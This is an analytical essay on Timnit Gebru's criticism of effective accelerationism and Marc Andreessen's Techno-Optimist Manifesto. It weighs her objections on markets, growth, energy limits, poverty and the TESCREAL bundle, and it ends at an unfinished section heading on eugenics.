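# Timnit Gebru on effective accelerationism and Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto

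## What are effective accelerationism and the Techno-Optimist Manifesto, and who is Timnit Gebru?

Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc, is a movement that advocates developing technology, especially artificial intelligence, as fast as possible and with little regulation. It began on Twitter in 2022. In October 2023, the American investor Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made a closely related case to a much larger audience in his essay "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto".

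Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, criticizes both effective accelerationism (e/acc) and the Techno-Optimist Manifesto. Much of the public argument over e/acc has been between accelerationists and people who think advanced AI may well cause human extinction, whom accelerationists call doomers. Gebru sides with neither camp. She and the philosopher Émile P. Torres place both in a family of ideas they call TESCREAL, and she thinks the argument between the camps distracts from what AI companies are doing to people now.

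### Gebru's work

Gebru's field is algorithmic bias, the tendency of automated systems to treat some groups worse than others. At Stanford she helped show that software could estimate the income, race, education and voting patterns of American neighbourhoods from the cars visible in Google Street View. While at Microsoft, she wrote *Gender Shades* with Joy Buolamwini. *Gender Shades* tested commercial face-analysis software and found that one system was about 35 percentage points less accurate on Black women than on white men. In 2019 she signed a letter calling on Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to the police.

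She had joined Google the year before, where she led a team on the ethics of AI with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 she and five co-authors wrote a paper on large language models, the kind of system that later powered ChatGPT. They called such models "stochastic parrots", meaning software that strings likely words together without understanding them, and warned about energy use, cost, opacity, prejudice and disinformation. Google's managers asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. Gebru asked who had reviewed the work and what they had written, and said that if Google wouldn't tell her, she would discuss a date for leaving. Google ended her employment at once and said it was accepting her resignation. She has always said that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored too much relevant research. About 2,700 Google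 employees and more than 4,300 academics and others signed a letter condemning the company.

A year later, on 2 December 2021, Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to document how AI affects marginalised groups, especially in Africa and among African immigrants in the United States. One of its first projects applied AI to satellite images of South African townships to study the legacy of apartheid. So she does not oppose technology as such. In a 2023 conversation with Torres, published by Truthdig as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, she described herself as a technologist who would rather be building things.

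All the harms she listed in that conversation were current. She spoke of Kenyan workers who filtered ChatGPT's output, one of whom said he had lost his family because of five months of this work. She accused AI companies of stealing artists' work for training data. When an audience member asked what policies would help, she named synthetic text polluting the information supply, the treatment and displacement of workers, the use of AI against refugees at borders, and false accusations based on face recognition.

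### The origins and doctrine of e/acc

The name "effective accelerationism" joins "effective altruism", a movement for doing the most good with limited resources, to "accelerationism", an older line of thought about speeding up capitalism and technological change. A Twitter user using the pseudonym Beff Jezos, a play on Jeff Bezos, announced it in May 2022. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, he presented it as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", and several users replied asking what on earth it was. The earliest known text is a newsletter from the same month by four pseudonymous authors: Jezos, bayeslord, zestular and creatine_cycle.

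Forbes revealed in December 2023 that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. By then he also had an AI startup, Extropic. The podcast episode *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)* (Adams and Hoffman, 2024) introduced him as its founder. Verdon, like Andreessen, therefore has a financial interest in the policy he recommends, though this is not an argument against it.

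Effective accelerationism was hostile to AI safety from the start. In March 2023 Jezos described the movement's beginnings in a live audio discussion, transcribed as diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023) ("pmarca" is Andreessen's Twitter name). The founders met in Twitter's audio rooms and talked about the meaning of life. They then bonded when they "started ripping on EAs and AI safety" (EAs are effective altruists) and on a wider "hallmonitor complex" of people who, as he saw it, want to control everyone else.

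The theory came a little later, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) posted on 10 July. It starts from the physicist Jeremy England's proposal that matter in a steady flow of energy tends to rearrange itself to absorb and dissipate that energy better, and that life may have begun this way. Jezos and bayeslord infer that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy. They see evolution as a special case of this, because things that copy themselves consume more, and intelligence as a faster version, because it lets a creature spot patterns that lead to resources. They call companies and states "meta-organisms" made of many people, and they consider capitalism a form of intelligence because it moves resources towards the meta-organisms most useful to civilisation.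 For them, the task of e/acc is to help this process along and so follow the "will of the universe". In practice that means a civilisation that grows, spreads beyond the solar system and uses ever more energy. Verdon speaks of climbing the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they command.

The last step of the argument is weak. England's hypothesis is about how matter organises itself, and the extension to companies and markets is the authors' own. Even if all of this holds, an outcome isn't good just because it is physically likely, and a tendency built into the universe hardly needs people to help it along. One reader made the point in a comment under the post, using the example of a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but instead explains that the universe wills her nutrients back into the soil.

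Their case against regulation is somewhat separate from the physics and easier to take seriously. They write that regulators work from simple models of a chaotic system they can only partly observe, that information decays on its way up a hierarchy, and that a corrupt official at the top can spoil everything below, whereas markets try many things at once. They borrow the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises in proportion to the variance in fitness within it, and conclude that rules which suppress variety slow progress. The analogy gives a reason to value experiment but no assurance about what the experiments select for. Fitness in Fisher's sense is only success at reproducing, and markets can just as quickly produce profitable uses of AI that harm people outside the transaction.

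Jezos and bayeslord credit the idea of capitalism as intelligence to Nick Land, the British philosopher whose work largely gave rise to contemporary accelerationism. Land treats capitalism as an autonomous force that is remaking society regardless of what people want, and some readers take him to expect the end of the human species. The founders of e/acc are more optimistic than Land, but not obviously more attached to humans. They profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and Verdon counts himself a post-humanist who thinks consciousness must move into non-biological forms to reach the stars. In response to the concern that AI could replace people with intelligent systems that aren't conscious, they assert, without showing it, that such "zombie" intelligences would lose out in competition to conscious ones.

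### The manifesto

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) is written for a general reader and drops the thermodynamics. Andreessen posted the essay on his firm's website on 16 October 2023. It runs to about 5,200 words, mostly in paragraphs of one or two sentences. The political scientist Henry Farrell counted the words "We believe" 113 times and likened the essay to a creed. The form matters for assessing the content because many of the claims come without an argument, and Andreessen offers a reading list "in lieu of detailed endnotes and citations".

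Andreessen opens by saying "We are being lied to." In his view, people are told that technology destroys jobs, health and the environment, when civilisation is built on it. He argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because populations in rich countries are shrinking and natural resources are limited, he concludes that only technology can sustain growth. And since "everything good is downstream of growth", he believes more technology can solve any material problem. His examples are vaccines, electric light, indoor heating and the Green Revolution in farming.

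Andreessen next argues that markets give technology its direction. He draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that knowledge of what people want is scattered among buyers and sellers, where no central planner can collect it, while prices convey it automatically. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their inventions create, and concludes that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". That ratio describes how innovators and the rest of society share gains, but not who bears any losses. Andreessen is just as confident about work, arguing that jobs can grow forever because technology makes workers more productive, productivity raises wages, and human wants are infinite. He also says a universal basic income would turn people into "zoo animals".

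Andreessen argues that technology and markets together form what he calls, borrowing Nick Land's term, the "techno-capital machine", a spiral in which falling prices create demand and demand leads to new products. In the same passage he declares a belief in accelerationism, which he defines as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development".

Andreessen devotes nine short paragraphs to AI. He calls it a "universal problem solver" and expects it, working with human intelligence, to find new cures and to prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He concludes, in the essay's most quoted claim, that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths a blocked AI would have prevented are "a form of murder". This follows only if faster development would bring those benefits sooner and would not cause deaths on a comparable scale. Andreessen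 argues for neither premise at any length, and doomers deny the second.

Andreessen also wants to raise everyone to the energy use of rich countries, then increase that a thousandfold, using nuclear fission and later fusion. He argues that cheap energy and cheap intelligence would drive prices towards zero and could support a human population of 50 billion or more, the figure that Fortune's *Marc Andreessen just dropped a 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'* (2023) put in its headline. Near the end of the essay, he lists many enemies, including "tech ethics", which is Gebru's field, and "trust and safety".

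Andreessen denies that his manifesto is utopian or political. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, disagreed the next day, and is plainly right at least about the politics. Andreessen opposes a basic income and central planning, and wants America and its allies to be militarily strong. These are political positions, even if people of more than one party could share them. The charge of utopianism is less clear-cut. Andreessen says he takes people as they are and expects change only at the margin, but that modest view fits poorly with his call for a thousandfold increase in energy.

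The essay closes with a list of 56 "patron saints of techno-optimism", including Adam Smith, Hayek, Nietzsche, Land, the fictional capitalist John Galt and Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian Futurist whose 1909 manifesto Andreessen paraphrases. @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord come first only because the list is alphabetical and the @ sign sorts ahead of letters, but their inclusion is a deliberate acknowledgement of e/acc. The phrase "effective accelerationism" does not appear in the text. Andreessen's doctrine also differs from Verdon's. Andreessen insists that the techno-capital machine "serves us" and that people will always be the masters of technology, whereas Verdon is content for intelligence to leave the human form behind, so an objection to one may not apply to the other.

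Andreessen Horowitz still promotes the manifesto. On 1 January 2026 the firm re-released Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) as *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* and presented the manifesto as a challenge to prevailing pessimism about technology.

### The seven ideologies in TESCREAL

Gebru and Torres's acronym, TESCREAL, appeared in 2023, before Andreessen published his manifesto and while the paper it came from was still a draft. In June of that year, Torres (2023) wrote "I coined the term" in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* and said it came from work with Gebru. DAIR's *TESCREAL*, an entry on the institute's website, credits both of them. Torres also reported that Andreessen's Twitter profile had for a while included the word "TESCREAList", so he knew the label months before he published the manifesto.

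The letters stand for seven movements or schools of thought. The definitions below largely follow Globaia, which condensed the paper's own for a general audience.

- Transhumanism is the belief that people should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds, to the point of becoming something "posthuman".
- Extropianism, the first organised transhumanist movement, grew up around the Extropy Institute from 1988 and combined a faith in limitless growth, intelligence and lifespan with libertarian politics.
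- Singularitarianism is the expectation that AI will begin to improve itself in a runaway loop and bring about a rupture in history, the Singularity, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil dates to 2045.
- Cosmism, in the modern form that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel set out in 2010, looks forward to humans merging with machines, spreading through space and re-engineering the universe.
- Rationalism here means the outlook of the community around LessWrong, a website that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, whose members try to reason better and in many cases conclude that AI is what matters most.
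- Effective altruism is the attempt to use evidence and calculation to do as much good as possible with limited resources.
- Longtermism is the view that, because vastly more people may live in the future than are alive now, shaping the far future matters more than nearly anything else.

People disagree about whether the seven ideologies belong together, not about these descriptions of them. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan doubts that the label is useful but defines transhumanism in almost the same way.

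"The TESCREAL bundle: Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence" was published on 14 April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a themed issue of the online journal First Monday. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical system that can do most or all of the intellectual tasks that people can. In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres trace the drive to build AGI to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They also object on engineering grounds that nobody can properly test a system for safety when nobody has specified what it is for.

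The acronym has no letter for accelerationism. In her 2023 conversation with Torres, Gebru said they might have to include "the new EACC thing" as well, and Torres replied that the acronym might need to get even clunkier.

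## What does Gebru object to in the manifesto, and do her objections hold?

Near the end of the manifesto, Andreessen writes that his enemies are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas". He says a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life has gone by a dozen names over six decades, including "tech ethics", "existential risk", "sustainability", "social responsibility", "risk management" and "trust and safety" (the work of limiting abuse and harm on online services). He calls these "zombie ideas" and traces many of them to communism.

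VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that Andreessen had singled out tech ethics and trust and safety teams as enemies. He didn't mention teams, but his distinction between ideas and the people who hold them is weak. A few paragraphs later he calls those who hold the ideas "captured" and says bitterness has given them mistaken values. He also lists the worldview of credentialed experts as an enemy and calls it delusional, unelected and unaccountable, words that fit experts better than a worldview.

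His own companies also do some of what he condemns. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* pointed out the next day that his firm has a written code of ethics and that Meta, on whose board he sat, has a large trust and safety workforce. Axios charitably suggested that the quotation marks around the names may signal that the concepts are fine but companies and governments have taken them too far. That may be so, but someone who thinks trust and safety is a good idea taken too far has little reason to call it a zombie, and Andreessen never says how much of it would be enough.

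Gebru's fullest discussion of the manifesto spends little time on its list of enemies. On 1 April 2024 she filled in as co-host of DAIR's podcast about AI hype and went through the essay with Alex Hanna, the institute's director of research. They reached the list late in the episode. Hanna remarked that existential risk and tech ethics came "all in the same breath", Gebru asked what stakeholder capitalism was, and they soon moved on to the essay's patron saints. Gebru had already concluded that Andreessen was "not even addressing us" but quarrelling within his own family, which is hard to reconcile with her field being on his list.

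Much of the episode consists of jokes about Andreessen's prose. Gebru makes her arguments in between, and some are much better than others.

### Who chooses the future

Andreessen complains that "we are told to be miserable about the future". Gebru replied that critics reject only "the future that these dudes want", and that everyone else could control their own. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"* had made much the same point when the essay came out. Its reporter professed to love technology such as hammers and indoor plumbing, and accused Andreessen of fighting a straw man. It also quoted Brian Merchant, who wrote a book about the Luddites, the English workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century. Merchant said they were protesting against uses of machinery that forced them into factories to compete for falling wages, not against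 technology itself.

Gebru's other statements support her position. When Satyanarayana asked what gave her optimism (*Timnit Gebru*, 2026), Gebru named Te Hiku Media, a small New Zealand company that builds tools for reviving languages. On her Mastodon profile, she says her book *Deep Unlearning* argues for "a technological future that serves our communities".

Andreessen's best reply is that markets already let people choose. In his account a willing buyer meets a willing seller, and "both sides benefit from the exchange or it doesn't happen". Anyone who dislikes a product can decline to buy it, which is more say than most people have over a regulator. This reply works for products that people buy for themselves, but not for a refugee whom a border agency screens with AI, because the agency is the buyer. Andreessen grants that machines remove choice from people's lives by making decisions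 for them, but answers that the freedom that material abundance brings more than makes up for it. However, the person who loses the choice may not be the person who gets the abundance. Gebru is right on this point, at least about critics like herself, though some of Andreessen's other targets, such as advocates of de-growth, do object to growth as such.

### Public money and other people's data

Gebru said it "drives me nuts" that people who praise the free market take the most money from the government. She mentioned Elon Musk's companies and Andreessen Horowitz's growing investment in military technology. She said they should stop taking handouts if they believe in free markets.

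This charge of hypocrisy is weaker than it sounds, because Andreessen doesn't oppose public spending. He writes that markets generate the wealth for "everything else we want to pay for", such as basic research, social welfare programmes and national defence. Hanna took this passage to mean that welfare programmes are unnecessary, but Andreessen goes on to say that profits don't conflict with a welfare system that protects the vulnerable. He also wants America to be militarily strong, so he can back a company that sells to the army without contradicting himself, though a subsidy would be more awkward to explain.

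Hanna's historical version of the argument is stronger. The manifesto describes markets paying for research, but in computing, publicly funded research often came first and markets profited later. The American government paid for ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew, long before anyone could profit from it. Andreessen's own career also began with publicly funded work. According to the Wikipedia article *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he co-created Mosaic, one of the first web browsers, in 1993 while working at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a publicly funded centre at the University of Illinois. He writes, "We had a problem of isolation, so we invented the Internet", without mentioning who paid. Markets may still be a good way to improve and spread an invention, but this history counts against treating them as the source of everything else.

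Gebru's other objection was that AI companies had taken everyone's data to train their models, and she said "that's theft. That's not free market, sir." Whether it is legally theft depends on copyright law, which the manifesto doesn't discuss. But her objection holds by Andreessen's own standard even without the legal claim. If a market exchange requires a willing seller, an illustrator whose work a company copied without asking has not taken part in one.

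### The 50-to-1 ratio

Andreessen claims that market innovation is philanthropic "by a 50:1 ratio", then writes "QED". Gebru and Hanna laughed at the "QED" but did not address the ratio, which deserves a closer look.

Andreessen's claim that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create comes from a real estimate, though his 50 to 1 ratio contains a trivial slip. If an invention creates $100 million of value and the innovator keeps $2 million, everyone else gets $98 million, a ratio of 49 to 1. His ratio compares the whole value with the innovator's part. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of the William Nordhaus paper behind the claim, puts the innovator's share at 2.2%, which makes the ratio about 44 to 1. The estimate covers American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. Nordhaus estimated that innovators capture about 7% of the gains in the first year, and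 that their profits then erode by about 20% a year as patents expire and competitors imitate or improve on the product. His follow-up, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), also made estimates for major industries and again concluded that innovators capture only a tiny fraction of the social returns.

Andreessen has the economics roughly right, which is a serious point in his favour, but he draws too much from it. Nordhaus's 2.2% covers only profits above the normal return on investment and risk-taking, so investors collect that normal return as well. "Philanthropic" is also an odd word, since elsewhere in the essay Andreessen quotes Adam Smith's remark that we don't owe our dinner to the butcher's benevolence.

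An average over the whole economy also hides large differences between industries. As the NBER summary explains, nobody can own the knowledge behind weather forecasting, so its benefits pass to the public in lower prices, while drug companies with strong patents may keep a large fraction of the gains. The ratio also doesn't show how the other $98 million is divided. It is 49 to 1 even if $90 million goes to people who were already rich. It would also be 49 to 1 if the invention did $150 million of damage, through pollution for example, to people who neither made nor bought it, even though the world would be worse off.

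The figure is also old, from before the rise of the smartphone. Nordhaus thought that software and internet firms might keep even less than others because imitators followed so quickly. *A Theory of Falling Growth and Rising Rents* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2019) describes an American economy in which a few firms have gained ground and market share has moved to companies that pay out less of their income to workers. This is a reason not to assume that the same 2% applies to the AI companies of the 2020s, though it doesn't overturn Nordhaus's estimate, which measures something narrower.

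### Limits to growth and who bears the cost

Gebru's third complaint is that Andreessen has "no concept of enough". His talk of boundless expansion reminded her of the extropians, and she joked that people like him resent rules such as the conservation of energy. She also objected to his description of nuclear fission as a "silver bullet" for virtually unlimited clean energy. She said the AI researcher Yann LeCun used to boast about how green nuclear power made France, but that the uranium doesn't come from "the middle of the Louvre". Niger, which has supplied it, bears the pollution and radiation.

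Andreessen does acknowledge that the use of natural resources "has sharp limits, both real and political". This is one of his reasons for relying on technology, which he defines as a way to make more with less. He adds that American carbon emissions per person are lower than they were a century ago. The case of Niger doesn't refute him either. It shows that producing clean energy harms some people, and the remedy might be safer mines and fairer contracts rather than less electricity. But people usually pursue such remedies under headings like "social responsibility" and "sustainability", both of which are on his list of enemies.

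Gebru's joke about energy is a stronger objection than she made it sound. Andreessen wants everyone to use a thousand times as much energy as people in rich countries use today. An average American uses energy at a rate of about 9 kilowatts. At that rate, 8 billion people would use about 72 terawatts, and a thousand times that is 72,000 terawatts. The Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, so even perfectly clean fusion on that scale would warm the planet by tens of degrees. With the 50 billion people he thinks the world could hold before it settles other planets, the heat would be nearly four times what the Earth absorbs from the Sun. He could propose moving the machinery into space, but he would then be conceding that energy use on Earth has sharp limits.

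O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, make the case about limits at length and criticize effective accelerationism by name. They argue that efficiency alone won't save resources because of the rebound effect: when a factory becomes more efficient, its owners tend to produce more rather than use fewer resources. They would cap resource use and aim for enough rather than the maximum. Like Gebru, they say that poorer countries supply much of the raw material and precarious data work behind AI while a few companies in rich countries take the value. Unlike her, they take seriously the prospect of AGI and even human extinction, so one can accept this objection without sharing her view of what AI can do.

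Researchers disagree about whether economies can keep growing while using fewer resources, and O'Neill and colleagues write from one side of that dispute. The heat calculation rules out Andreessen's thousandfold increase in energy use on Earth, but not a doubling, which would still transform life in a country like Niger.

### Poverty and the "universal problem solver"

Andreessen says technology can fix problems including poverty, and he calls AI a "universal problem solver". Gebru said that poverty is "a social problem". She said people in the industry could help end it, but they would have to give up some of their privilege, and "it's more fun to create a machine god".

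Gebru and Andreessen are each right about a different kind of poverty. Where a whole country is poor, sharing its income equally leaves everybody poor, and growth has done far more than redistribution to end that poverty. Gebru's sarcasm about the Green Revolution ("nobody's starving anymore, don't you know?") doesn't refute this, because higher yields did feed many people. In a rich country, though, the food and houses already exist, and people go without because they can't pay. More technology may lower prices, but it doesn't settle who should pay for people who still can't afford food or housing.

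Gebru and Andreessen are even both somewhat uneasy about a universal basic income. Andreessen fears it would make people dependent on the state, while Gebru dislikes the version she attributes to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in which the industry keeps the money and everyone else gets just enough to keep buying its products. She preferred the scheme that Michael Tubbs tried as mayor of Stockton, California.

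All of this would hold however well AI worked. Hanna separately doubted that a universal problem solver could work at all. She said that earlier systems with that kind of name had "failed spectacularly" and that "there's no such thing". Gebru agreed that this had been going on since AI began. The best-known example is the General Problem Solver of the late 1950s, which could solve logic puzzles but little else.

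The history is accurate, but recent events have made the inference from it outdated. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's AI model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs. On the day of the release, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, that was stronger than the one OpenAI had published in September. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*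 (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) says that Alpöge guided the search for the Riemann proof and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Still, Claude is a general-purpose system, one of the kind of language models that Gebru and her co-authors called stochastic parrots.

Gebru's public position hadn't softened by that autumn. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), broadcast in October, she spoke of "faulty, unreliable systems" that their makers market as all-knowing. In November she told the journalist Gil Duran, in his *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026), that "magical machine gods don't exist". Both interviews came after OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes but before the Riemann proof. She is still right if she means that no AI is infallible or good at everything, but wrong if she means that general systems can't solve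 very hard problems.

Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a program like Lean can catch every mistake. In the 2024 episode, Gebru and Hanna discussed a New York City chatbot that told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips, which is illegal. Models have improved enormously since then, but a shop owner who asks about the law still has no program like Lean to check the answer.

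### Where the reading strains

Andreessen calls it "a form of murder" when people die because an AI that would have saved them was blocked. Gebru took this as a claim about people who don't exist yet, paraphrasing it as "not letting the future digital colonizers exist is murder". Some longtermists think it would be a grave loss if vast numbers of happy digital people never came into being. Hanna had introduced the line as longtermist, but she corrected herself on air, saying it was "a slightly different argument" about deaths that AI could prevent. Gebru then called it "a cousin" of the longtermist argument.

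Hanna's correction is right. Andreessen's examples are car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, which kill people who already exist. He does want a much larger population, but he values the extra people for their ideas and never says that failing to create them is murder. His claim has a different weakness. If failing to build something that would have saved lives is a form of murder, then every investor who could have funded a vaccine and chose something else is guilty of it too. Earlier in the episode, Gebru mentioned a possible example of such a choice, an online companionship site that she said Andreessen's firm had backed.

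Gebru's reading of the passage on population is less defensible. Andreessen writes that "developed societies are depopulating all over the world, across cultures". The passage reminded her of pronatalists, people who want higher birth rates, and she said that those in Silicon Valley wanted white people to have children. She then named "the great replacement theory", the conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing white populations with immigrants. Hanna agreed, and Gebru added that Andreessen was "not being subtle about it at all".

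Nothing in the passage supports the racial motive that Gebru and Hanna attribute to Andreessen. The phrase "across cultures" suggests he isn't worried about one race, and birth rates in Japan and South Korea are among the lowest in the world. He doesn't mention immigration there. He is arguing that a shrinking population can't be a source of growth, so growth has to come from technology. Elsewhere he welcomes the recruitment of "smart people around the world" and writes that technology "doesn't care about your ethnicity". He is wrong to suggest that the total human population may already be shrinking, since it is still growing. The word "pronatalist" fits him well enough, because he hopes for 50 billion people and lists depopulation among the enemies.

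Gebru's research may explain why she heard eugenics in the remark about birth rates. In the 2023 conversation that Truthdig published, she said her interest had been primarily in "the eugenics angle of the whole AGI movement". Other parts of the manifesto offer better support for that reading. Gebru picked out the sentence in which Andreessen says that smart people and smart societies outperform less smart ones on virtually every measure. Andreessen also paraphrases Marinetti, replacing "poetry" with "technology", and Marinetti later co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto.

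## Why does Gebru group accelerationists with people who fear extinction by AI?

Andreessen's list of patron saints doesn't include Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known doomer, or Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* drew wide attention to the dangers of AI. On DAIR's podcast, Hanna guessed that this was because Andreessen was attacking them. Gebru agreed, but called the dispute "a family infight". She said that people like Bostrom and Yudkowsky "cycle between utopia and apocalypse" and happened to be in the apocalypse phase. She expected the two sides to talk it over at a party and shake hands over a couple of million dollars.

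The joke reflects an argument that Gebru and Torres had been making since 2023. In their view, both camps expect AGI to be immensely powerful, come from the same communities, and imagine a vast posthuman future in space. The camps disagree about how fast to develop AGI and how dangerous it is, but both draw attention away from the harm AI does now.

### Gebru's part and Torres's part

Gebru said on the podcast that talk of AGI was giving her "eugenics vibes", so she proposed a paper to Torres, a former longtermist. The draft became unwieldy because the people in it kept moving between movements. Sam Altman, for example, had been "kind of an effective altruist" and then started talking about the cosmos. Torres suggested defining the whole bundle of seven ideologies first, and told Gebru she could veto the strange acronym for it. Gebru found the acronym useful because many of these people don't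 hold exactly one of the ideologies but are "around them all the time".

Accelerationism is a small part of the paper First Monday published. In a 2025 summary of the DAIR paper, Anuja Jaiswal lists Andreessen among billionaires who subscribe to the ideologies or share their techno-utopian vision. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which is keyed to the paper's sections, briefly mentions e/acc as a "new variant".

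Torres made the detailed case for including e/acc. It appeared in Truthdig as *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* in December 2023, soon after OpenAI's board fired Altman and then took him back. Gebru's institute, DAIR, evidently approves, since its page on the bundle refers readers to Torres for e/acc, but the evidence and wording are Torres's. Torres would not add a letter to the acronym for either e/acc or "doomer", because both are variants of the movement it already describes.

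### What the camps share

Andreessen expects AI to be powerful. He writes that we are "poised for an intelligence takeoff", using the doomers' word for a rapid jump in what AI can do. But he and Yudkowsky disagree about what AI is as well as how risky it is. In another 2023 essay, Andreessen describes AI as code that people own and control, no more likely to come alive than a toaster, whereas Yudkowsky expects AI to pursue aims of its own.

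The shared ancestry is well documented on the doomers' side. Globaia lists both Bostrom and Yudkowsky as active extropians in the 1990s. In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, whose mission, as Truthdig quotes it, was "to accelerate toward artificial intelligence". The investor Peter Thiel gave it more than $1.6 million. People who feared AGI, or belonged to movements that did, also helped fund the companies trying to build it. The founders of the AI company DeepMind secured money from Thiel after the 2010 Singularity Summit. Open Philanthropy, an effective altruist funder, gave OpenAI $30 million, and Sam Bankman-Fried's companies put $500 million into Anthropic.

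Gebru's cycle fits some of these people better than others. Elon Musk signed a letter in 2023 calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems and founded his own AI company, xAI, three months later. Yudkowsky doesn't fit the cycle, because he changed his mind only once, from wanting to speed AI up to wanting to ban it.

Among the accelerationists, Verdon has clear ties to the extropians and effective altruism. His company's name, Extropic, uses a word the extropians popularised, and he told an interviewer that effective altruism and e/acc "align on quite a few things". Torres offers less evidence for Andreessen, mainly that he put "e/acc" in his Twitter profile and has similar ideas. Andreessen's debt to Nick Land suggests a different source, an older form of accelerationism. O'Neill and colleagues explain that this form seeks a way out of capitalism's problems by intensifying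 capitalism.

Torres's best evidence concerns the distant future. Verdon wants humanity to climb the Kardashev scale, and Toby Ord, a co-founder of effective altruism, proposes adding a level to it. Ord estimates that humanity currently uses about 12 trillion watts. A civilisation that used the energy of the whole accessible universe would have about 4 × 10<sup>46</sup> watts. William MacAskill, another co-founder, writes that if future people are well enough off, a civilisation twice as large is twice as good. Verdon tries to distinguish e/acc from transhumanism by saying that e/acc isn't loyal to biology, but as Torres points out, most transhumanists aren't either. Bostrom even thinks that permanently ruling out a transformation of human nature might be an existential catastrophe.

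Torres concedes that the two camps want to maximise different things. Verdon wants to maximise energy use, while longtermists want to maximise value, such as the total amount of pleasant experience. Torres thinks this makes little practical difference, since more energy could support more happy people. But a galaxy full of machines that feel nothing could use a great deal of energy without containing any pleasant experience. Verdon does say he wants consciousness to spread, and calls its loss the worst outcome, but nothing in his thermodynamics requires consciousness to spread.

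### The extropians and the manifesto compared

Gebru said the manifesto "sounds exactly like the extropians" and wondered whether the effective accelerationists would have bothered with a new name if they had known about the extropians. Max More, who co-founded the Extropy Institute, listed five principles in the 1993 version of *The Extropian Principles*.

| Extropian principle | Closest idea in the manifesto | Match |
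|---|---|---|
| Boundless expansion: no limits to intelligence, lifespan or growth into the universe | Intelligence and energy should keep rising, and "our descendants will live in the stars" | Good, except that Andreessen doesn't promise an unlimited lifespan |
| Self-transformation: improving oneself through reason and by augmenting body and brain | We should turn ourselves into "the kind of people who can advance technology" | Poor: he means technical education, practical skills and teamwork |
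| Dynamic optimism: positive expectations lead to action, and pessimism fulfils itself | Pessimism about technology is a lie, and advancing technology is a virtue | Good |
| Intelligent technology: using science to overcome the limits of biology and environment | There is no material problem "that cannot be solved with more technology" | Partial: he wants to overcome nature, but has little to say about redesigning the body |
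| Spontaneous order: free people and markets coordinate better than planners | Prices do what no central planner can | Very good |

Torres also links Andreessen to the extropians through their opposition to the precautionary principle, the idea that new technology should wait until it is shown to be safe. Extropians proposed a "proactionary principle" that also counts the harm done by not building something. Andreessen attacks the precautionary principle by name, and he appeals to the same kind of harm when he claims that slowing AI "will cost lives."

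The match on spontaneous order is the closest in the table but the weakest evidence of kinship, because More and Andreessen both draw on Hayek, as do many free-market economists with no interest in posthumans. Self-transformation is the most distinctively transhumanist of the five. It hardly fits the manifesto, but it does fit Verdon, who wants to fund the merging of humans and machines and calls this the "transhumanist path forward". So Gebru's "exactly" is about right for e/acc but too strong for Andreessen. Among the doomers, Bostrom and Yudkowsky kept the extropians' hope of a posthuman future but lost the optimism about AI.

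### The eugenics claim

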